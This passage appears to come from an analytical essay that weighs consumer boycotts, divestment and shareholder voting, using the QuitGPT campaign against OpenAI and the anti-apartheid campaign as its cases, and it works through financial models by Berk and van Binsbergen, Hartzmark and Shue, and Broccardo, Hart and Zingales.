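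Americans also began deleting the ChatGPT app. Alberto reports in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that uninstalls rose by 295 per cent after the Pentagon agreement, while the organisers claimed almost 600 per cent. Neither figure shows how many people left. If 50,000 Americans delete the app on an ordinary day, a rise of 295 per cent brings the number to 197,500. That increase would be striking, but it would not endanger a company with more than 900 million weekly users. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people may have reinstalled it later.

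That weekend, Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Claude had made most of that climb earlier, rising from 42nd to the top ten after Anthropic advertised it during the Super Bowl in February, and it had stayed there since, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Anthropic's refusal had also given it a lot of free publicity. ChatGPT's share of the American market for chatbot apps had already fallen from 69.1 per cent to 45.3 per cent in the year to January 2026, so some of the people who switched that weekend would probably have left anyway.

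The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter, thought QuitGPT was promising because it had one target and good alternatives were easy to find. TechRadar was less sure that leaving was easy for people who relied on ChatGPT for work. Both could be right, since casual users can switch in minutes but heavy users, who are more likely to pay, have more to give up.

### What the cancellations cost OpenAI

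Alberto imagined that 10 million people would leave and that 5 per cent of them had been paying. That makes 500,000 lost subscribers. At $20 a month, they would cost OpenAI

500,000 × $20 × 12 = $120 million a year.

If the organisers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations is right, OpenAI would lose $48 million in revenue. The organisers also claimed to have reduced the company's market value by $1.5 billion. Its shares did not trade publicly, so they presumably got this figure by multiplying the lost revenue by about 30.

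OpenAI kept growing. Its annualized revenue rose from about $24 billion in March to $40 billion by August, according to Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, Hess (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT was close to one billion weekly users, a target OpenAI had once hoped to reach by the end of 2025. An OpenAI product manager put the number at 1.2 billion on 2 November, according to Sacra.

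Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın gelir artışı yavaşladı* (2026) gives the latest revenue figure, an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November. This is hard to reconcile with Mills (2026), who reported in *Scoop* in September that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The definitions may differ, for example if the higher figure included contracts that had not yet brought in money.

| 2026 | Weekly ChatGPT users | Annual revenue rate | $120 million as a share |
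|---|---|---|---|
| March | More than 900 million | $24 billion | 0.5% |
| July and August | Nearly 1 billion | $40 billion | 0.3% |
| November | 1.2 billion | $50 billion | 0.24% |

If the $70 billion figure is right, the share is only 0.17 per cent. OpenAI grew despite the boycott, but it might have grown slightly faster without it. Webrazzi reports that revenue in November was about 20 per cent below the company's target, which implies a shortfall of roughly $12.5 billion. A loss of $120 million would explain about 1 per cent of that. Stronger competition and falling prices are much better explanations. According to Webull's article, the price of using leading American models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July.

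### Did OpenAI change its conduct?

OpenAI did change the Pentagon agreement. In early March, a few days after announcing it, Altman said the company would add wording that prohibited intentional use of its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to the organisers, he also admitted to staff that he had handled the deal badly. The boycott probably added to the pressure, but so did OpenAI's employees, lawyers who criticised the published terms, and comparisons with Anthropic, all in the same few days. The change was also a fairly small concession, and OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a customer. Altman had already claimed that the agreement ruled out mass surveillance, so the new wording made an existing promise clearer.

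The evidence on political spending is weaker. Brockman dropped his planned $25 million donation to the pro-AI group that OpenAI researchers had criticised, but there is no public evidence that he was responding to customers. Cancelling that donation also fell short of QuitGPT's demand for an end to all such donations.

Bad publicity seems to explain these events better than lost sales do. OpenAI revised the agreement while the dispute was getting heavy news coverage and before it could have known how many subscribers it would lose for good, which fits King's finding about media attention. Without OpenAI's internal messages from those days, we can't tell whether executives were worried about customers, employees or something else.

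### Free users and rival companies

Most ChatGPT users don't pay, so when one of them leaves, OpenAI saves the cost of computing their answers but now also loses some advertising revenue. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that advertising revenue reached an annualized $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays. Divided among roughly 1.15 billion free users, that is about $2.60 each a year. A subscriber who pays $240 a year brings in as much revenue as about 90 free users.

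Whether OpenAI gains or loses money when a free user leaves depends on how much computing that person used. A heavy user in a country where OpenAI shows few advertisements could easily cost more than $2.60 a year. But losing free users could hurt OpenAI even if it saved money in the short term, because some of them later subscribe and investors take the total number as a sign of the company's prospects.

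Large customers are worth far more than individual subscribers. Businesses provided more than 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in March. At the University of Edinburgh, one QuitGPT supporter collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. That contract brings in as much as about 4,200 subscribers, and the university can cancel it with one decision. Fruit of the Loom's experience suggests that such campaigns deserve more effort than they usually get.

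The effect of a boycott also depends on where the customers go. If 500,000 people move their $20 monthly subscriptions from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI loses $120 million a year and Anthropic gains the same amount. This is a good result for someone who objects to OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon, because it rewards the company that refused them and shows other companies that refusing can attract customers. But Anthropic will probably spend much of the money on training its next model, so people who think the race to build more powerful AI is itself the danger would have to stop paying for any frontier company's AI. The industry would then lose the whole $120 million, but people who depend on these tools at work would find such a boycott much harder to join.

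## Investors and companies: selling, voting and the South African test

Selling a company's shares usually doesn't reduce its revenue the way cancelling a subscription does, because another investor buys them. The company got its money when it first issued the shares, perhaps decades ago, and gets nothing when investors resell them.

Selling could still influence the company in two ways, as Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) explain in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. The new owners might press it to behave better, but this is unlikely because the sellers probably cared more about its conduct than the buyers do. Hirschman's Nigerian railway similarly lost its most demanding customers. Selling might also push down the share price and so raise the company's *cost of capital*, the return that investors demand for financing it. For example, a mining company whose investors demand 8 per cent won't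 open a mine that it expects to return 7.9 per cent.

### How little selling raises the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen imagine that some investors refuse to hold "dirty" companies, while the rest care only about risk and return. The rest then have to own all the dirty shares. They want a slightly higher return for holding more of them than they otherwise would, and the increase is roughly

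MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²).

- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that shares earn over a safe investment.
- V is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's value.
- γ is the share of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold those companies.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns of the targeted companies and those of all the others. It equals 1 if they always move together.

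A high correlation makes the result small. If the two groups of shares rise and fall together, an investor who swaps one for the other takes on little extra risk and so needs little incentive to do it.

For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen used a premium of 6 per cent, a targeted share of 27 per cent, a refusing share of 2 per cent and a correlation of 0.93:

6% × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%.

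Their own figure is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 per cent, and the small difference comes from rounding. A targeted company that raised $1 billion would have to earn about $44,000 a year more for its investors, which would hardly change any decision. They also tried other assumptions:

| Wealth that refuses | Market value targeted | Correlation | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.0044 points |
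| 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.0079 points |
| 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.106 points |

They concluded that socially responsible investors would need to hold over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. At exactly 80 per cent, the formula gives a rise of about 0.9 percentage points.

The model covers a single period and assumes that every investor weighs risk against return in the same way and that dirty shares are about as volatile as the whole market. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore checked it against the record of an index of companies that meet certain social standards, which the largest social index fund tracks. When a company joined the index, its share price rose by about 0.24 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. They found no sign of a large effect, but they could have missed a small one because investors may have anticipated some of the changes to the index.

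The estimate applies to the shares of large public companies, which have many potential buyers. A borrower that depends on a few banks could be hurt much more if those banks stopped lending.

### Higher financing costs can make polluters dirtier

Even if divestment did raise the cost of capital, it might not reduce pollution. Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that polluters become dirtier when capital is more expensive, because cleaner equipment costs a lot at first and pays off slowly.

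Their model values a project at C/(r − g), where C is next year's cash, r is the cost of capital and g is the cash's growth rate. Suppose a cement company can keep an old kiln that brings in a steady $10 million a year, or build a cleaner one that brings in $5 million next year and grows by 5 per cent a year. At a cost of capital of 10 per cent, each is worth $100 million. At 11 per cent, the old kiln is worth $91 million and the cleaner one $83 million, so the company keeps the old kiln.

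In a 2024 version of the paper, Hartzmark and Shue tested this on American companies from 2002 to 2020. They compared greenhouse gas emissions per million dollars of revenue in the dirtiest fifth of companies and the cleanest fifth. The dirtiest emitted 261 times as much. When their cost of capital rose by one percentage point, they emitted 6.2 tons more per million dollars of revenue, while the cleanest companies' emissions hardly changed. Companies in the dirtiest fifth that fell into financial distress increased their emissions by about 40 to 75 tons.

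Clean companies have little carbon to cut. The insurer Travelers emitted 33,477 tons in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. Martin Marietta could cut its emissions by less than 1 per cent and save as much carbon as Travelers emits in a year. Yet sustainable funds mostly rewarded already clean companies for large percentage cuts.

The 6.2 tons is small beside the dirtiest companies' average of roughly 1,300. Combined with Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate that divestment barely raises financing costs, it implies that divestment at today's scale adds only about 0.03 tons per million dollars of revenue. Hartzmark and Shue also accept that a large enough increase in financing costs would shrink or close a polluter, reducing its total emissions. Someone who wants the industry to disappear can therefore accept their findings and still favour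 divestment, but many more investors would have to divest.

### When a majority vote does better than selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, used Hirschman's terms to compare selling shares with voting them. In their model, each company does h dollars of harm unless it pays d dollars to become clean. Society gains from the change if h is greater than d. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight λ between 0 and 1, so someone with a λ of 0.1 would pay up to 10 cents to spare others a dollar of harm.

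Suppose shareholders vote on whether a company should become clean, and managers must obey. An investor who owns a fraction s of the company votes yes if

λ × [h − (1 − s)d] > s × d.

The right-hand side is the investor's own loss. The left-hand side is the benefit to everyone else minus the other shareholders' losses, all multiplied by λ, which measures how much the investor cares. For someone who owns a tiny part of many companies, s is close to zero, so even a very small λ is enough.

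The paper's example is DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic chemical called PFOA instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost about $19 million and prevented about $350 million in harm. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of DuPont, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million, and it would have needed a λ of about 0.01 to vote for burning the chemical. Based on the American stock market's value when the paper was written, an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole market would have lost 19 cents. The example is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues had no evidence that the family took part in DuPont's decision.

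Selling requires much more concern for others. People who divest accept lower returns, and selfish investors partly offset the effect by buying what they sell. If a fraction μ of investors divests from all dirty companies, the number of companies that become clean is

μN − μ(1 − μ)k,

where N is the number of companies, and k is larger when cleaning up costs more or the remaining investors are readier to buy. With 100 companies, 30 per cent of investors divesting and a k of 50, the result is 30 − 10.5, or about 20 clean companies. If k is 200, the formula gives a negative number, which means that no company changes. Berk and van Binsbergen's high correlation suggests that other investors would indeed be very ready to buy.

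In the model, investors divest only if they think their own sale does enough good to justify the cost. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody with a λ below about 0.04 would divest. The same people would still vote for a clean-up, because a vote costs each of them almost nothing and binds every shareholder, much as a tax does.

Voting achieves more than divestment only if most shareholders care at least slightly about others. If most are completely selfish, they vote to keep polluting, and divestment by the minority may achieve a little. Broccardo and colleagues also thought workers might achieve more than customers by refusing to deal with a dirty company, because highly qualified workers are harder to replace. That supports Turner's view that a few scarce AI researchers have more power over their employer than most people do.

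### Do the votes bind managers?

The case for voting depends heavily on managers having to obey the result. In the United States they usually don't have to, because most shareholder proposals on social questions are advisory. Few of these proposals win anyway. Broccardo and colleagues report that 3 per cent of environmental and social proposals got a majority in 2016 and 20 per cent in the first half of 2021. Support then fell, and by 2024 only a handful were passing.

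Shareholders have a binding vote on who sits on the board. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, complained that the company was unprepared for a move away from oil and persuaded enough large investors to elect three of its candidates. Two years later, Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. The new directors may have changed smaller decisions, but electing them did not give shareholders control of the company's strategy.

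Some companies have an owner who can outvote all the other shareholders. Broccardo and colleagues mention Mark Zuckerberg's control of Facebook, now Meta. Google's founders together hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, so no shareholder campaign over military AI could win there without the support of at least one of them.

A takeover can also undo a vote. Suppose DuPont's shareholders had voted for the $19 million clean-up. A bidder could have offered them $10 million more than the company was worth after the vote, cancelled the clean-up and made $9 million. Each small shareholder would have had a reason to accept, because one refusal wouldn't have stopped the deal. Takeover defences now make this harder.

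Most investors also hold their shares through funds, which cast the votes for them. The law may discourage fund managers from voting for anything that lowers returns, even if their clients would accept the loss. Some funds now ask clients how to vote, but this helps only if the clients answer.

Proposals can influence managers even when they aren't binding. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study of individual plants which found that companies reduced toxic releases and greenhouse gases after environmental investors submitted proposals to them. The study is evidence that persuasion and publicity can work, but it doesn't test their theoretical result, which is about votes that managers must obey.

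### How often engagement succeeds

Investors more often write to managers or meet them in private, which they call *engagement*. The best-known study, *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015), followed one large asset manager that pressed 613 American companies from 1999 to 2009. The asset manager succeeded in 18 per cent of its 2,152 attempts. It succeeded in 24 per cent of those on corporate governance, such as executive pay, but only 13 per cent of those on environmental and social questions, or about 160 attempts. Success took a year and a half on average, and was more likely when the company had a reputation to protect and when other investors or outside groups joined in.

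An earlier draft, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2012), shows that the asset manager itself recorded the successes. One was a technology company's plan to take back and recycle its products. The asset manager had contacted the company three times, but Greenpeace had already been demanding improvements. The company might well have adopted the plan anyway, so 13 per cent is better read as how often companies did what the asset manager asked than as how often they did it because the asset manager asked.

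After successful engagements, share prices rose by 7.1 per cent more than expected over a year. Many of the changes were therefore probably good for business, or at least cheap, and managers had little reason to resist them. The study offers much less evidence on whether an investor could persuade an oil company to leave its oil in the ground.

### Polaroid and the passbooks

Broccardo and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their model is that it holds people's concern for others fixed. A divestment campaign can increase that concern, and each famous institution that joins gives newspapers another story. The campaign against apartheid, South Africa's system of white rule and racial segregation, is the best long-running test of whether this effect matters.

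The camera company Polaroid was one of the first corporate targets of the campaign against apartheid. In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist there, and Ken Williams, a photographer, found a sample identity card for a South African government department. Black South Africans had to carry passbooks that controlled where they could live and work, and the government used Polaroid's instant cameras and film for some of the photographs. Hunter and Williams organised the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers' Movement and called for a boycott. They wanted Polaroid to leave South Africa, condemn apartheid publicly and give its South African profits to liberation movements.

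Polaroid sent a group of employees to South Africa and in January 1971 announced what it called an experiment. The company would stay for at least a year but stop selling to the government, and its local distributor, Frank & Hirsch, would improve the pay and training of black staff. Williams resigned, and Polaroid dismissed Hunter in February.

The distributor, Frank & Hirsch, did raise pay. But in 1977 a former employee, Indrus Naidoo, supplied evidence that the distributor was still secretly selling to the government. The *Boston Globe* published the story that November, and Polaroid immediately ended the distributor's contract and withdrew from South Africa.

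The workers' campaign very probably caused the 1971 reforms, since Polaroid had shown no sign of planning them. It also made the 1977 withdrawal possible, because it led Polaroid to make the public promise that its secret sales broke. But Polaroid left only when a different insider revealed those sales seven years later. Leaving also cost Polaroid little, since South Africa provided well under 1 per cent of its sales. The withdrawal ended Polaroid's part in the passbook system, but the passbooks survived until 1986.

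### The Sullivan Principles

In 1971 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, became the first black director of General Motors. At that year's annual meeting he supported a church's proposal that the company leave South Africa. The proposal got less than 2 per cent of the vote.

Sullivan then tried to make staying useful. In March 1977, 12 American companies signed a code he had written for those operating in South Africa. The Sullivan Principles required:

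- workplaces without segregation,
- fair employment practices and equal pay for equal work,
- training for black workers, and more of them in management, and
- help with housing, schools and health outside work.

More than 100 companies eventually signed, and consultants graded them each year. Signatories desegregated canteens and toilets, promoted some black employees and spent heavily on education. But American companies employed only about 1 per cent of South Africa's workers, and opposing apartheid itself was not at first part of the code. Many universities agreed to keep shares in companies that signed, so the code also helped companies resist demands to leave. In late 1984 Sullivan extended the code to require signatories to work against apartheid laws.

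In May 1985 Sullivan publicly gave South Africa two years to abolish legal apartheid and said he would tell companies to leave if it did not. Legal apartheid was still in place in June 1987, when he called for every American company to withdraw and for a trade embargo.

His code improved the working lives of thousands of people, and some companies would probably have done less without it. But it failed by his own test, because it did not change the laws.

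### Did divestment hurt companies?

NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* reports that about 150 educational institutions had sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa by the end of the 1980s. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found that announcements of political pressure, or of companies' withdrawals, had little discernible effect on the value of companies and banks with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. The paper suggested that the campaign mainly moved shares and operations to more indifferent owners.

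Berk and van Binsbergen's formula predicts this result, but part of the explanation is simply that South Africa accounted for very little of most of these companies' business. If a company earned 1 per cent of its profits there and lost all of that profit, its shares might fall by about 1 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. So the study is good evidence against a large effect on companies' value, but it can't exclude a small one.

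Roughly 200 American companies nevertheless left in the second half of the 1980s. Executives complained of a "hassle factor", meaning the time they spent on protests, shareholder meetings and questions from the press. Many American cities also refused to buy from companies that stayed, which, unlike selling shares, directly reduced their revenue. But South Africa was also in recession and its currency had collapsed, so profits earned there were worth much less in dollars. General Motors had been losing money there before it announced its departure in 1986. Some companies would have left without any campaign, though probably not so many in so few years.

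When companies left South Africa, less often changed than it seemed. General Motors sold its business there to local managers, who went on making its cars under licence. Kodak went further and stopped its other divisions from supplying the country. Only withdrawals like Kodak's deprived South Africa of anything, and even then the country could often buy from competitors.

### Did it move banks and governments?

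South Africa's most serious financial crisis came from its lenders. In July 1985, after months of uprising in black townships, the government declared a state of emergency. At the end of the month, the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. Many foreigners expected President P. W. Botha to announce major reforms in a speech on 15 August, but he offered very little. The currency fell sharply, and on 1 September the government froze repayments on about $14 billion of the country's $24 billion foreign debt.

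When a bank refuses to renew a loan, the borrower has to find cash or another lender, which a company doesn't have to do when an investor sells its shares. Banks also don't want to be the last to lend to a country that may be about to default. South Africa could not easily replace the banks that left, whereas in Berk and van Binsbergen's model other investors readily buy the shares that are sold.

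Campaigners were only partly responsible for Chase's decision to cut its lending to South Africa. Churches and cities had threatened to move their deposits from banks that lent there, which made the business less attractive. But Chase's chairman, Willard Butcher, later said the bank had acted to protect its assets and had never meant to bring about political change. The uprising had made the loans look dangerous. Chase would probably still have cut its lending without the campaign, though perhaps later or by less.

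There is stronger evidence that the campaign moved governments. Students, churches and unions spent years persuading American cities and states to divest. From late 1984, protesters arranged to be arrested outside the South African embassy in Washington. In October 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The act banned new investment, most new loans, and imports such as coal, steel and farm products. Television pictures of police violence would have created pressure for sanctions anyway, but the campaign had already built support in many members' home districts. Robert Massie's *Loosing the Bonds* (1997) traces how these local fights grew into a national movement.

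Governments could then raise companies' costs in ways that divesting universities couldn't. In 1987 Congress stopped US companies from subtracting their South African taxes from their US tax bills, which raised the combined tax rate on South African profits from about 58 to 72 per cent. The oil company Mobil blamed this change when it sold its South African business in 1989.

Ivo Welch, who co-wrote the 1999 study, argued in a 2014 lecture that even the sanctions seemed to have had "zero effect economically" (Daily Bruin, 2014). He pointed out that the Johannesburg stock market had shown no statistically significant change. That is weak evidence about the whole economy, because exchange controls kept South African savings in the country, where pension funds and insurers had few other places to invest. A student at the lecture replied that divestment was a political tool rather than an economic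 one. This fits the history better, since the campaign's clearest achievement was helping to get sanctions through Congress.

### Did it help end apartheid?

In February 1990 Botha's successor, F. W. de Klerk, lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela. Negotiations led in 1994 to the first election open to all South Africans.

Historians mainly credit black South Africans with ending apartheid. They made the country increasingly difficult to govern, from the strikes of 1973 and the Soweto uprising of 1976 to the township revolt of the mid-1980s. Black trade unions became powerful enough to stop work in mines and factories. Apartheid also damaged the economy, which needed more skilled workers than the white minority could provide. The decline of the Soviet Union deprived the ANC of an important supporter and made de Klerk less afraid that negotiating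 would bring communists to power. The economist Philip Levy gave most weight to these causes in *Sanctions on South Africa: What Did They Do?* (1999) and thought trade sanctions had done little economic damage.

Sanctions may even have hardened the government at first. In the whites-only election of 1987, a party that thought Botha was reforming too much became the official opposition, and he kept the country under emergency rule.

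The evidence that losing foreign credit mattered is stronger. After 1985 South Africa had to export capital to repay its debts, which held back growth. In 1989 the governor of its central bank, Gerhard de Kock, warned that the country's relations with the rest of the world were unlikely to improve much without political reform. When de Klerk asked white voters in 1992 whether to continue negotiating, his supporters warned that a no vote would bring back isolation and sanctions, and 69 per cent voted yes. This is good evidence that economic pressure influenced white opinion, although voters also feared civil war.

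Mandela thanked American campaigners when he visited in 1990 and asked them to keep sanctions in place until negotiations had gone further. As an ANC leader, he had good reason to encourage his allies, but he was also well placed to judge what his opponents feared. Apartheid was already failing, and foreign pressure probably made negotiations start sooner, perhaps by a few years. Selling shares helped indirectly, by building support for sanctions and making South Africa a less respectable place to do business, but nobody has shown that apartheid would have survived if universities had kept their shares.
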